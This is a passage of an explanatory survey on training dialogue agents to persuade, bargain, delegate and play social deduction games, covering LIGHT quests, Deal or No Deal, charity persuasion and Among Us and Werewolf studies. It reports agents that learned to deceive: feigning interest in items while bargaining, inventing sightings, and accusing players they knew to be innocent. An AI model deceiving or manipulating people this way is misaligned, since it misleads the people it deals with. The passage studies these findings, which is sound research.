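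In the transcripts, the learner seems to make repeated attempts more than it follows a plan. In one success, it played a frightened young soldier whose goal was to make a guard take off his shield. The soldier said he needed a new shield, and the guard complained that his own was tiring him and hugged the soldier. After the soldier thanked him for the hug, the guard took off the shield. In one failure, the learner played a cat that wanted a prisoner to drop some poison. The cat said the poison smelled good, so the prisoner gave it to the cat. The prisoner then had no poison to drop, and the cat had no way to give it back.

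Rewarding agents only for success helps explain this result. If an agent's early attempts at a goal all fail, they all score 0, so training doesn't favour an attempt that got halfway. The three-turn training already took about five weeks on eight graphics processors. Some of the hard goals may also have been impossible for any speaker, because in the human games the other player could hand over objects as well as talk. The result is good evidence that these agents did not learn to plan, but it doesn't show that agents can't learn to plan from such a reward.

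### Bargaining with people

The partner in LIGHT had nothing to lose, but three years earlier, in *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) had trained agents to bargain with a partner who did. Two players divide a handful of books, hats and balls. Each has its own hidden values for the items, which add up to 10 points for the whole pool, and both score 0 if they fail to agree. The researchers collected 5,808 such negotiations between people, trained a network to imitate them, and then let a copy learn from reward by bargaining with the original.

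The researchers kept the original network fixed because the messages drifted away from English when both networks learned. The press later turned this drift into an alarming story about bots with their own language. According to Gizmodo, Lewis told a reporter that the team had wanted bots that could talk to people.

Unlike the LIGHT agents, these agents composed their own sentences. Before speaking, some also drafted ten possible messages, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the one with the best average result. The table gives each agent's average score, with failed negotiations counted as 0, and the share of its negotiations that ended in a deal.

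| Agent | Score against imitation model | Deals | Score against people | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Reward training | 7.1 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Looking ahead | 7.3 | 92.9% | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Reward training raised the agent's score by 1.7 points against the fixed partner but lowered it by 0.4 against people. The agents had learned to hold out, often by repeatedly rephrasing the same demand, while the imitation model tended to give in. People often preferred to walk away with no points, and many did so against the agent that combined both methods. That agent still outscored its human opponents, 4.6 to 4.2, but it earned slightly less than the imitation model had, and the people earned much less than the 5.8 they got against the imitation model.

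Lewis and colleagues also report that their agents learned to deceive. In one negotiation, the agent had two hats worth 5 points each, and the books and the ball were worth nothing to it. It first asked for everything except the ball. When the human refused, it said it needed the hats and the human could have the rest, which looked like a concession. It got its full 10 points. The agent never stated a falsehood, but asking for the books could lead a partner to think it valued them. Nobody had programmed this tactic, and they found numerous cases of it. They note that the people in the training data were generally honest, so imitation alone would make deceptive lines unlikely, but a search for high reward can still pick them.

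### Elicited or persuaded?

Prabhumoye and colleagues describe their agent's task as persuading its partner. Whether the task counts as persuasion depends on what persuasion requires of the listener.

The agent does persuade its partner, if persuasion is defined loosely. Kline, in *Persuasion*, quotes a dictionary that defines it as an attempt to induce change in an audience's attitudes or behaviour. The content of the agent's words changed what the partner did, since random topics worked much less well. The partner was also free in one sense, because the engine offered it other actions. A loose definition is practical for anyone worried about such systems, because they can measure whether behaviour changed without settling what goes on inside the listener.

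Stricter definitions of persuasion require more than this. In *What is Persuasion?*, Worthington sets out five features that the scholar D. J. O'Keefe finds in clear cases: the attempt succeeds, the persuader intends it, the other person has some freedom, the influence works through communication, and it changes the other person's mental state. The LIGHT agent clearly succeeds and works through communication, but the change in mental state is the hardest feature to grant. The villager who was offered a coat removed a cloak because the network behind the villager rated "remove cloak" as the action people were most likely to take after such a conversation, not because the villager had weighed anything up. Even if people had played both characters, we would say that the songbird provoked the wasp rather than persuaded it.

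The partner may not count as an agent in a stricter sense. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts something as an agent, roughly, only if it would behave differently once its actions began to have different effects. If blows in LIGHT began to injure the attacker, the learner's frozen partner would keep hitting as before.

It is more accurate to say that the agent elicited actions from its partner than that it persuaded the partner to take them. The agent learned which remarks tend to come before which actions in a model of human play. People who persuade others need a similar skill, but they also have to deal with listeners who have a reason to refuse, and the LIGHT partner had none. The bargaining results show how much this can matter, since tactics that worked on a compliant model drove people away.

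### Partners that can refuse

Later experiments still use a fixed partner, but the partner is now a language model playing someone with views of their own. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda, 2026) uses a method closely related to the topic method to train an agent that asks for donations to a children's charity. The agent learns to choose among 27 strategies, such as praising the listener or appealing to the charity's credibility, and a retrieval system then finds a suitable line from conversations between people. The reward rises with agreement and with the size of the donation, and falls if the listener agrees and later backs out. Adding this penalty made listeners back out less often and slightly increased donations.

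The simulated donor is not always realistic, however. In the sample conversation, when the agent asks how much the donor would like to give, the donor slips into the fundraiser's role, asking whether $2 would feel comfortable and explaining what that could buy.

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, reward the speaker for changing the listener's opinion instead of for getting the listener to act. The listener starts with a view on a contested claim and chooses a stance after reading the speaker's message. The further that stance moves towards agreeing with the claim, the larger the speaker's reward. This comes closer to O'Keefe's fifth feature. Even a small model with 3 billion parameters improved significantly, and the improvement carried over to listeners built on other models.

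*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the partner the most developed reasons to resist. Each partner has a hidden profile with the reason for its reluctance. It may hold a firm belief, feel that its identity is under threat, dislike pressure, or be torn between two wishes. Its instructions also make it permanently resistant to any strategy that the speaker repeats more than twice without progress. Repeatedly rephrasing one demand should therefore fail here, as it did with people.

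The speaker, a model with 4 billion parameters, learned little from a reward based only on the final decision. It won full acceptance in 24.2% of 120 test scenarios, compared with 35.8% when a second model also graded its strategy. The training method compares four conversations from the same scenario and favours what the better ones did. When all four end in the same decision, a reward based only on that decision can't show which conversation was better.

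Liu and colleagues therefore added a reward for progress within the conversation. After each reply they copy the conversation and put three yes-or-no questions to the partner, for instance whether it is more open to the proposal than before. They read off the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and discard the copy, so the speaker never sees the questions. If Bₜ is the average of P(yes) − P(no) over the three questions after turn t, the reward for that turn is

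rₜ = (Bₜ − Bₜ₋₁) / 2.

The speaker thus receives a reward for making the partner more receptive, even if the partner has not yet decided. Combining this reward with the final reward raised full acceptance to 52.5%. Using it alone gave only 19.2%, because the speaker learned to make the partner more receptive without getting it to commit.

Unlike the LIGHT agents, the trained speaker opened about 80% of conversations with a question about the partner's concerns, then turned to concrete plans and requests for a decision later on. Nobody had instructed it to follow this order. The untrained model also asked fewer questions as conversations went on, but it offered far fewer concrete plans. This pattern is better evidence of a multi-turn strategy than anything in the LIGHT results, although the progress reward scores each step separately and so requires less foresight than a single reward at the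 end.

The speaker's success varied with the partner. In a smaller set of scenarios, it won full acceptance 52% of the time with the model it had trained against, 75% with GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% with Claude Haiku 4.5. All these partners were language models playing roles. The speaker has not yet been tested with people, who were the harder opponents for the bargaining agents of 2017.

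## When an agent can act for itself, does it still get its partner to act?

Later in 2020, Ammanabrolu and colleagues trained LIGHT agents that could act as well as talk. The agents earned the same reward whether they reached a goal themselves or talked their partner into doing it. In tests, agents that could only act reached their goals about ten times as often as agents that could only talk.

### The dragon's egg

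LIGHT's characters originally had personas but no goals, so the researchers collected 7,486 quests in a dataset called LIGHT-Quests. Crowdworkers received a character, a setting and one action, and wrote down why the character might take that action. Each quest has a short-term motivation that takes minutes to satisfy, a mid-term one that takes hours or days, and a long-term one that takes weeks or months. The crowdworkers also wrote a timeline of what the character would do before and after the action.

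In one quest, a dragon meets a knight on a crumbling cliff. The knight has the dragon's stolen golden egg. The dragon's short-term motivation is to recover the egg and punish the knight. In the longer term, it wants to return the egg to its hoard and build the largest hoard of any dragon. On its timeline, it takes the egg, hits the knight ten minutes later, and eats him 15 minutes after that.

People then played quests with a fixed model as their partner, producing 2,111 demonstrations that average 2.2 actions and 10.7 lines of dialogue, counting both sides. In one, the person playing the dragon threatened to burn the knight alive, gave him ten seconds to tell his story, and then took the egg, though the knight said he would have given it if asked.

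A model called the Dungeon Master scored how well players' lines suited the situation, and players could act only once they had enough points. The demonstrations may therefore contain more talk than people would have chosen.

### Two rewards

The game engine gives the trained agents a single reward, which is 1 when the world reaches the goal state and 0 otherwise. The engine checks after every action, whichever character took it. If the goal is for the dragon to have the egg, the dragon can take it, which the researchers call *self act completion*, or talk the knight into giving it the egg, which they call *partner act completion*.

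These labels record who took the last action, so they don't fully separate talk from action. If the dragon persuades the knight to put the egg down and then picks it up, that counts as self act completion.

Asking the knight can complete the dragon's quest only because the engine gives the reward no matter who acts. If it rewarded only the dragon's own actions, a line of dialogue that made the knight hand over the egg would earn nothing. Nobody told the agent to use its partner or gave it a reason not to. The reward also doesn't depend on what the knight loses.

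The second reward, from the Dungeon Master, is for natural speech and doesn't depend on how the knight responds. If the human demonstration of a quest contains n lines, the agent gets 1/(2n) for saying one of those lines, at most once per line. It gets another 1/(2n) whenever the Dungeon Master ranks its line among the most likely ones in that situation. With n = 5, a line that meets both conditions earns 0.2, and five such lines earn 1, as much as the quest itself.

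### Two networks and a switch

The agent has four main parts:

- An encoder reads the setting, the character's persona and motivation, and everything said and done so far, and turns this text into numbers that the other parts use.
- An action network chooses among the 4,710 actions that appear in the demonstrations.
- A dialogue network chooses among their 22,672 lines of dialogue.
- A switch decides whether the agent acts or speaks.

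During training there is also a critic, a network that estimates V(s), the reward the agent can still expect from situation s. After each step, the training method compares what happened with what the critic expected:

A = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Here r is the reward from that step, s′ is the new situation, and γ is 0.99. If A is positive, the choice the agent just made becomes more likely.

Suppose the critic's estimate is 0.4 when the dragon demands its egg. If the knight hands it over and the quest ends, A is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, ignoring any reward for natural speech, and the dialogue network becomes more likely to make such demands. If the knight only puts the egg on the ground, the engine gives no reward yet, but the critic's estimate may rise to 0.8, which would make A 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.4, or about 0.39. Because both networks share the critic, the dialogue network can get credit for talk that makes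 the dragon's own next action easier.

The switch between speech and action is much cruder, allowing one action after every k lines of speech. In training, k matches the ratio of speech to action in the human demonstration of that quest, and in testing it matches the average ratio. The agent therefore learns what to say and which actions to take, but it never chooses between asking its partner to act and acting itself.

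The timing still matters. Replacing this switch with one that triggered an action every three steps lowered the best agent's success rate from 0.420 to 0.274.

### Acting beats asking

Ammanabrolu and colleagues tested the agents on 211 new quests. The table compares agents that learned from scratch with the best pre-trained version, whose encoder was first trained on Reddit conversations, commonsense statements adapted to the fantasy world, and LIGHT. "Goal" is the share of quests in which the agent or its partner reached the goal, and "natural" is the share in which the agent met the target for natural speech.

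| Agent | Goal, from scratch | Natural, from scratch | Goal, pre-trained | Natural, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts only | 0.478 | – | 0.469 | – |
| Acts and speaks | 0.418 | 0.118 | 0.420 | 0.330 |
| Speaks only | 0.036 | 0.165 | 0.040 | 0.341 |
| Speaks only, no reward for natural speech | 0.053 | 0.052 | 0.067 | 0.095 |

People reached their goals in 0.6 of quests while the researchers were collecting the demonstrations.

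Being able to talk made the agents slightly worse at reaching their goals, probably because the switch made them spend many of their turns talking when they could have been trying actions. An agent that could only talk succeeded in about 8 of the 211 quests.

Prabhumoye and colleagues' talk-only agents did far better, but their goals were often actions the partner was likely to take anyway. In LIGHT-Quests, the goals belong to the agent's own character, and many involve hitting or hugging someone. If the dragon's goal is to get an egg, the knight can hand it over, but if the goal is to hit the knight, the dragon has to do it itself. Some quests were therefore probably impossible for a talk-only agent, and the low scores understate how often talk works when the partner can help.

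Pre-training nearly tripled the rate of natural speech for agents that could both act and speak, but it hardly changed how often they reached their goals. Other pre-training mixtures did harm. An agent whose encoder had learned only from LIGHT and its quests had a success rate of 11.5%. Reinforcement learning helped more consistently. The best agent reached its goal and spoke naturally in 30.3% of quests, compared with 14.7% for an agent with the same pre-training that was then trained only to imitate people.

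### Natural speech and effective speech

When the researchers removed the reward for natural speech, talk-only agents got their partners to complete more quests. The number rose from about 8 to 11 for the agent trained from scratch and from about 8 to 14 for the pre-trained one, while natural speech fell by more than two thirds. Ammanabrolu and colleagues conclude that the lines needed to convince a partner often conflict with the lines the Dungeon Master scores highly. The numbers are small, but both agents changed in the same direction.

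The figures for quests that met both goals suggest that aiming for natural speech interferes with getting the partner to act more than the reverse. With the speech reward, the pre-trained agent spoke naturally in 34.1% of quests but met both goals in 3.0%, or about one in eleven of the quests where it spoke naturally. Without that reward, it got its partner to act in 6.7% of quests and met both goals in 4.1%. The Dungeon Master therefore counted its speech as natural in about 60% of its successful quests, compared with fewer than 10% of all quests.

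Effective remarks were usually natural, but they made up only a small share of all natural remarks. A dragon could plausibly say many things to a knight, and few of them would get him to hand over an egg. A reward for plausibility encourages all of them equally.

### What the transcripts show

The results for the agent that could both act and talk don't separate goals completed by its own actions from those completed by its partner's. If its talk worked as rarely as the talk-only agent's, partners would account for roughly a tenth of its successes, but this is a guess. The appendix has three transcripts of each kind. The researchers picked them from successful episodes, so they show only that both kinds occurred.

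In one partner completion, a witch in a prison tower needs a dirty wooden bucket for a potion. She tells a fairy to give her the bucket "or I'll feed you to my cat!", and the fairy obeys. In another, a military commander who needs sand to plan a battle asks, "Where's the sand?", and a villager gives him some. In the third, an adviser has to bring the king his pet. He tells a wizard, "You're not the lion, I need to get the lion out," and the wizard hands over a large pet lion.

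One of these lines is a threat, one is a question, and one is barely a request, yet all three earned the same reward. The switch determined whether the witch could speak or act on that turn, so she did not choose to threaten the fairy instead of picking up the bucket, which was in the room.

A self completion can also depend on the partner. In one episode, a sheriff wants to hit a lawyer with a shield, but the lawyer takes the shield first. The sheriff shouts at him to stop, the lawyer puts the shield on a wine rack, and the sheriff takes it and hits him. The shout may have helped, but the episode counts as a self completion.

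Some of the goals are odd. For example, a queen wants to get to a large stone fireplace and completes her quest by picking it up.

### When is it worth asking?

A simple rule describes the choice that the switch never let the agent make. Let the goal be worth 1. Let p be the chance that the partner does what the agent wants after being asked, and q the chance that the agent succeeds by itself. If talking costs c and acting costs d, the agent should delegate when

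p − c > q − d.

For the agents that learned from scratch, the best talk-only score gives p = 0.053, and the best act-only score gives q = 0.478. Asking is then better only if the penalty for acting exceeds the penalty for talking by at least 0.425, over two fifths of the goal's value. For the pre-trained agents, this threshold is 0.402. LIGHT penalizes neither acting nor talking, so on these averages the agent should act.

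The result reverses if the agent can't do the thing itself. Suppose the dragon wants the knight to smile. Then q is 0, so acting is pointless, and asking is worthwhile whenever p is greater than c. With p = 0.053, c would have to be below 0.053, but that value of p is an average that includes quests in which the partner could not help. For Prabhumoye and colleagues' best agent, well-chosen talk raised the chance of getting a gesture in a new setting by about 0.24, so talking would be worthwhile for any c below that.

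An agent may also be able to ask first and act if the partner refuses. If asking doesn't make acting harder, this beats acting straight away when

p(1 − q + d) > c.

With p = 0.053, q = 0.478 and d = 0, asking first is worthwhile if the penalty for asking is less than about 0.028. This condition is much easier to meet than the first, because a refusal no longer means failure.

Talking in LIGHT seems to have had a larger downside than this. The agent with both abilities was trained with the speech reward, for which p was 0.036, so asking first could have added about 0.019 to its success rate. But its rate was 0.060 below the act-only agent's. On this rough estimate, the opportunities to act that it missed by talking lowered its success rate by about 0.08, around four times what talking could have added.

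These are averages, and the rule is more useful when applied to a particular partner. The knight who said he would have given up the egg had a p close to 1, so asking him would have been better if grabbing the egg carried any real risk. An agent needs some way to recognise such partners, and it can't use that knowledge if its ratio of talk to action is fixed.

### More varied quests

A follow-up, *Situated Dialogue Learning through Procedural Environment Generation* (Ammanabrolu, Jia and Riedl, 2021), gave the agents more varied practice. Most of the original quests involved getting an object or hitting or hugging someone, and agents learned the rarer kinds poorly. The researchers built a series of models that generate a new quest, then add the characters, objects and neighbouring locations it requires. About 89% of the quests in the generated worlds were achievable.

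Agents trained first on the original quests, then on sets in which rare kinds of quest became steadily more common. On the same number of test quests as before, the pre-trained agent's success rate rose from 0.420 to 0.506, and natural speech rose from 0.330 to 0.382. Starting with the most balanced set helped less. Variety helped only when the worlds made sense, since randomly chosen contents lowered success to 0.335.

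The higher success rate is closer to the human figure of 0.6, but it doesn't show that agents became better at getting help. The switch still imitated how often people spoke and acted, and the results again combined completions by the agent itself with those by its partner.

### Delegation with language models

Newer experiments give a better idea of p and q for current models. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested customer-service agents in a simulated phone company. The agent and the customer can both change the same world. The agent can change the customer's account, but it has to talk the customer through steps that only the customer can take, such as turning off airplane mode or restarting the phone.

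Compared with a version in which the agent controlled everything, having to work through the customer lowered GPT-4.1's success rate by 18 percentage points, to 34%, and o4-mini's by 25 points. These losses are substantial, but far smaller than the gap between acting and talking in LIGHT. The agents also did better with a patient office administrator than with a retired librarian who found technology overwhelming.

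Those scores are now out of date. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* leaderboard lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3%, so this model can work through the customer and lose less than one percentage point. However, the customers are language models instructed to cooperate, whose goal is to get their phones fixed. With such a partner, p and q are almost equal, and the choice depends mainly on cost.

A partner's skill matters as well as its willingness. *ARE*, a 2025 study of agents working with simulated apps, replaced each app with an agent that could use it, so the main agent had to message these agents to get anything done. Teams of only Llama 4 Maverick completed 8.5% of tasks, and teams of only Claude 4 Sonnet completed 29.3%. Mixed teams completed between 16% and 19%, whichever model was in charge. More delegation helped the weaker model make fewer errors, but it didn't give the stronger one better results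 for the same number of tokens (the units of text that models read and write).

This fits a broader pattern in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). Using several agents instead of one improved performance by as much as 80.8% on financial reasoning that could be split into parts, and reduced it by as much as 70.0% on planning that had to proceed step by step. The gains tended to shrink as the single agent got better. A practical rule from this work is that teams help when one agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time, that is, when q is low.

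Yang and Shi (2026) applied the rule to customer service in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, and it held up poorly. They divided one agent's job among three copies of the same model. One talked to the customer, one updated the database, and one advised on company policy. Success fell by 28 points on average. In the two cases where the rule predicted a benefit, it fell by 13 and 22 points.

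A copy of the same model is no more capable than the original, and instructions passed to it can get lost or garbled. In this study, the copy in charge of the database carried out only about a quarter of its orders exactly as written, partly because the copy giving the orders couldn't see the specifications of the database tools. A better design might pass on instructions more reliably, so the result is mainly evidence against this particular arrangement.

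### Agents that learn when to delegate

Some newer systems do learn the choice that LIGHT's switch left out. Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026), in *History Matters*, add "delegate to agent j" to each agent's list of actions, alongside doing the task and doing nothing. Agent i's reward for a step is

Rᵢ = αR̄ − βCᵢ,

where R̄ is the reward for the result and Cᵢ is the cost of what agent i did, while α and β put the two on a common scale. As in LIGHT, R̄ is the same whoever does the work. But doing a task has a cost, and delegating it usually has a smaller one. An agent that looked only at its own reward would ignore the cost to the partner that does the work, so the training goal is the total reward of the group.

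In the simplest version, a partner has to obey. Lu and colleagues also consider partners that can refuse, and show why memory helps. In their example, A can give up 0.1 to give B a benefit of 1. Later, B can give A a benefit of 9 without giving up anything. If B remembers what A did, it can choose to help A only if A helped first, which gives A a reason to help. If B sees only the present situation, it can't reward A for helping, so A has no reason to give up the 0.1.

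Other systems train the delegating model and leave its helpers unchanged, much as LIGHT keeps its partner fixed. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes Puppeteer, in which a central model learns which helper should take the next turn. Kimi's Agent Swarm also trains only the main agent, according to *SearchSwarm* (2026). The model in *Uno-Orchestra* (2026) decides at each turn whether to answer by itself or split the task among others.

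The closest successor to the talking dragon is the Conductor, from *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025). It learns through reinforcement learning to write instructions for much larger models, and the team soon outperforms each of those models alone. Unlike the knight, these models already tend to follow instructions, so the Conductor mainly has to learn which model to ask and how to describe the job.

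To apply the choice rule, an agent also has to estimate its own chance of success. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes a junior agent that updates this estimate as it works and hands the task over once continuing has a higher expected loss than deferring. Its mathematical analysis shows that the extra loss from bad decisions depends on the estimate's accuracy. Being confident and wrong is the most damaging error, because the agent then keeps going when it should ask for help.

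*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested whether language models make such choices well when they know the costs and how partners behave. In each of 324 scenarios, a model made three decisions in a row, such as whether to rely on a partner, check its work, help it or take over. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice all three times in 314 scenarios (97%). The other six models did so in 57% to 82% of scenarios.

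A common mistake was to buy tests that cost more than they were expected to save. In one scenario, testing a junior source cost 0.30 and reduced expected later losses by only 0.046, but six of the seven models bought the test. Claude Sonnet 5 tested in 29 of 32 scenarios where the best choice was not to test.

Some models made the opposite mistake of choosing a small immediate saving over learning about their partner. An agent learns how well its partner does a task only by delegating it. A dragon that always grabs the egg never finds out that the knight would have handed it over. So when an agent will meet the same partner again, asking can be worthwhile even if acting is more likely to succeed this time.

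## How do agents learn to sway a group's vote or plan?

When a group decides by vote, a speaker has to persuade several listeners, whereas the dragon had to persuade only one knight. Some of those listeners may want the opposite result. Researchers study this in social deduction games, in which a small hidden team knows who everyone is and the majority has to work it out by talking. Members of the majority share a goal but can't be sure that a speaker is a teammate.

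### A text version of *Among Us*

In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained language models to play a text version of the video game *Among Us*. One player is the imposter and the rest are crewmates. Players move around a small grid of rooms, and each reads a description of its own room and who is in it or leaving. Crewmates have tasks to finish and see nothing while they work on one. The imposter can kill a crewmate in the same room, but then has to wait before killing again.

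When a player reports a body, everyone gathers to talk. Each living player speaks twice, for at most 20 tokens a turn, and then votes to eject someone or abstains. The player with the most votes leaves the game, and a tie ejects nobody. The crewmates win if they eject the imposter or finish all their tasks. The imposter wins when only one crewmate is left.

Unlike the LIGHT agents, these crewmates had no human games to imitate. They started from RWKV, a general language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write English but played the game badly.

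### Why winning teaches little about speech

In plain reinforcement learning, the crewmates get a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, plus some reward for completing tasks. A game often runs to tens of thousands of tokens per player, so the final reward gives almost no information about whether any one sentence helped. A crewmate can name the right suspect and still get −1 because the others weren't convinced, or talk nonsense and get 1 because the others finished the tasks.

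Votes have the same problem, because a player who votes wrongly can still win if most of the others choose correctly. Sarkar and colleagues first taught one model to identify imposters. When they then trained it only to win, it quickly lost the skill and voted for every player with equal probability.

They therefore added separate training signals for listening and speaking. Before the discussion and after each message, the game program prompts every living crewmate to say whom it would vote for, and records the probability each crewmate gives to each suspect. These answers don't affect the game, but the program can score them immediately because it has a record of who the imposter is.

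The *listening loss* for a crewmate is

L = −log π(q | τ),

where q is the true imposter and τ is everything the crewmate has seen and heard so far. A crewmate who gives the imposter a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 1.39, and one who gives 0.60 has a loss of 0.51. Training pushes this loss down directly, as it would with any set of labelled examples. The crewmate learns which sightings and which remarks point to the imposter.

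Listening training alone raised RWKV's accuracy at picking out the imposter from 20% to 62%. A version with 169 million parameters reached 60% after this training, compared with 22% for a 7-billion-parameter version without it.

There is no list of correct sentences to learn speaking from, so speaking needs a reward. Let B be the sum, over all living crewmates, of the probability each gives to the true imposter. The *speaking reward* for a message is the change it produces:

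r = B(after) − B(before).

Suppose a game started with six players, one crewmate is dead, and Green is the imposter. Each of the four living crewmates has four suspects, so a blind guess gives Green a 0.25 probability of being the imposter. Three crewmates are at 0.25, and Yellow, who saw something odd, is at 0.40. Yellow says, "Player Green is leaving Room (0,1)", which is where the body lay.

| Crewmate | Belief in Green before | Belief in Green after |
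|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Blue | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Pink | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Yellow (speaking) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Sum | 1.15 | 1.80 |

Yellow earns 0.65 whether it saw Green leave or made the sighting up, provided the others react in the same way. An invented sighting misleads the listeners about where Green was, but the reward measures only their belief about who Green is, which becomes more accurate.

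The imposter's speaking reward has the opposite sign, so Green would lose 0.65 by making that remark but would earn 0.40 with a reply that lowers the sum from 1.80 to 1.40. Training therefore directly rewards the imposter for making the others believe something false.

The rewards for successive messages add up to the total change in belief over the discussion, so repeating a point that everyone already accepts earns nothing. But the sum doesn't measure how many votes the agent wins. Raising one listener's belief from 0.25 to 0.90 earns 0.65 but may win only one vote, while smaller shifts in three listeners could win three.

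### What the crewmates learned

Sarkar and colleagues tested the crewmates in games with five players, four rooms and four tasks each. A model with only listening training played the imposter and one of the crewmates. The untrained models won less than 20% of their games. Training on winning alone raised the win rate a good deal, and adding the listening loss raised it a good deal more. Crewmates that were also trained with the speaking reward won twice as often as those trained on winning alone.

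The speaking reward contributed only a small part of this. Crewmates without it already shared their suspicions in coherent sentences, and better listeners made more use of those suspicions. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for teaching agents to listen, but much weaker evidence for rewarding them for what they say.

The researchers then let the imposters adapt too, training both sides in rounds of self-play. Within a few rounds, the crewmates' win rate settled between 0.51 and 0.56, depending on the training run. The crewmates from the first round already did fairly well against these imposters, so their strategy didn't work only against weak opponents.

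The trained crewmates accused other players, while the untrained model's messages drifted into role-play. In one game, Orange and Purple both said Green was the imposter, Green answered "Shut Up!", and the group voted Green out. Naming a player generally made the others more likely to vote against that player, so a blunt accusation was often enough to earn the speaking reward.

Crewmates also cited evidence, often invented, such as who was leaving the room with the body. Sarkar and colleagues describe them as saying whatever was most convincing, and consider this potentially dangerous outside the game. The researchers don't know whether larger models would do the same. A small model may misremember what it saw, and the reward doesn't encourage accuracy.

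The trained imposters accused someone else and copied the way crewmates talked. Crewmates who had not seen the murder tended to back other players' claims, which sometimes helped the imposter. In one game, only three players remain, and Pink is the imposter. Pink blames Orange. Purple names Pink as the imposter, but then says that Pink killed Orange, who is alive and in the discussion. Purple then votes against Orange, and Pink wins. These agents did not always vote in line with what they said, even when they had no reason to mislead anyone.

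### Silence as a code

Language drift was the simplest of three problems that arose during training. When the penalty for departing from the original language model was too weak, the agents began to output random tokens in discussions and stopped improving. Tuning the penalty carefully fixed this.

In the oddest failure, crewmates that all trained together learned to say nothing. Each produced only a line break on its turn, so the imposter was the only player who spoke, and the crewmates voted it out. In a related version, the crewmates all waited in the starting room, where they could either witness the murder or vote out whoever left.

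These crewmates won nearly every game in the first round of self-play. They had invented a signal in Lewis's sense, with silence meaning "I am a crewmate". It worked only because every crewmate followed the same rule and the imposter had not learned to stay silent too.

To prevent this, Sarkar and colleagues froze one crewmate after its listening training, so its behavior stopped changing. It kept talking whatever the others did, so a rule of ejecting whoever speaks would often eject a teammate. The learning crewmates had to find a way of talking that worked with a partner that had not adopted their convention.

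The last failure came from the tokens the agents used to act. Each action, such as going north, had its own token, and rewarding good actions made these tokens more likely everywhere, including in the middle of a conversation. Training the agents to predict their next observation as well fixed this and preserved their command of ordinary language.

This training also made the agents' messages sound like the game's own descriptions. The line about Green leaving a room is worded just as the game would report it, so a message that reads like a sighting may come partly from the training as well as from anything the agent saw.

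### Can a win be enough after all?

Two studies from late 2026 re-examined how much agents can learn when rewarded only for winning. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained one player at a time among fixed partners in six games, with a reward of 1 if the player's side won and 0 otherwise. The results were erratic. In Werewolf, where hidden werewolves kill villagers by night and everyone votes to remove a suspect by day, the average reward rose to about 0.88, then fell to about 0.38. In Avalon, where a hidden evil team tries to sabotage missions, it rose only from 0.23 to 0.39.

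The Assassin role in Avalon was an exception. Even if the evil side loses the missions, its Assassin can still win by guessing which player is Merlin, a good character with secret knowledge. An agent that always played the Assassin improved steadily. It learned to give short, agreeable answers during the discussions and focus on the final guess. Winning was a useful training signal here because so much depended on that one decision, but the agent learned to infer other players' roles rather than to persuade them.

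*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from the same kind of reward. The researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B on three hidden-role games against the larger Gemma-3-27B. Qwen3-4B won 33% of games before training, 57% after imitating the winning turns of stronger models, and 81% after reinforcement learning on wins and losses. On three games it had not trained on, its win rates at the same stages were 39%, 40% and 54%.

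Two features of their method may explain the difference. First, the model already played reasonably well before it began to learn from reward, so there was useful behaviour to reinforce. Second, the researchers played each starting deal eight times, with the same roles and seats, and compared the results, so a win from a lucky deal counted for less than a win from a deal where most of the other attempts had failed.

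They also found that training worked best when they trained one seat and froze the agent's teammates. When one model trained in every seat on both teams, it improved at first but collapsed after about 90 updates, producing messages that ran on until they hit the length limit. All twelve runs with frozen teammates finished without a collapse. Sarkar and colleagues froze a crewmate for a different reason, but in both cases a partner that didn't change helped keep training stable.

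In Werewolf, the villagers, who are the majority side, learned to coordinate. The Seer, a villager who can check one player's identity each night, revealed its findings in 63% of cases instead of 35%. The villagers all voted for the same player in 64% of rounds instead of 35%. In 37 of 60 games they united against a werewolf on the first day, and they won 36 of those games.

By the main checkpoint, the hidden side accused a player it knew to be innocent in 34% of its speeches, up from 22%, and stated something it knew to be false in 8%, down from 13%. The game's record can expose a false statement about an earlier vote but can't easily refute a suspicion. Nobody rewarded this shift, and checking statements only against the record would have suggested that the agents were becoming more honest.

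The two sides differed greatly in how well their skills carried over to new opponents. The table shows win rates before and after reinforcement learning, averaged over all six games.

| Side | Against the training opponent | Against a new opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 44.4% → 61.1% | 40.8% → 57.2% |
| Hidden team | 51.9% → 74.4% | 37.5% → 37.5% |

The majority's gain was about as large against Qwen3.8-27B, which the agent had never met, as against Gemma, but the hidden side's gain disappeared against Qwen. Sharing what you know and voting together should help against almost any opponent, while the success of a deception depends on what a particular listener tends to believe.

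Training for 240 updates instead of 180 raised the win rate on the training games to 86% but lowered it on the other games from 54% to 45%. Messages also became formulaic, and one agent wrote that it needed to eat some cheese before it guessed its own clue.

### Rewarding influence directly

Zhang and colleagues also tried rewards for specific social skills. In one Avalon task, the agent makes a single remark about a proposed team. The others vote on whether to approve the team twice, once without seeing the remark and once after seeing it. The difference between the two votes shows the remark's own effect, much as swapping messages does in Lowe and colleagues' test. All five models improved at getting the intended result.

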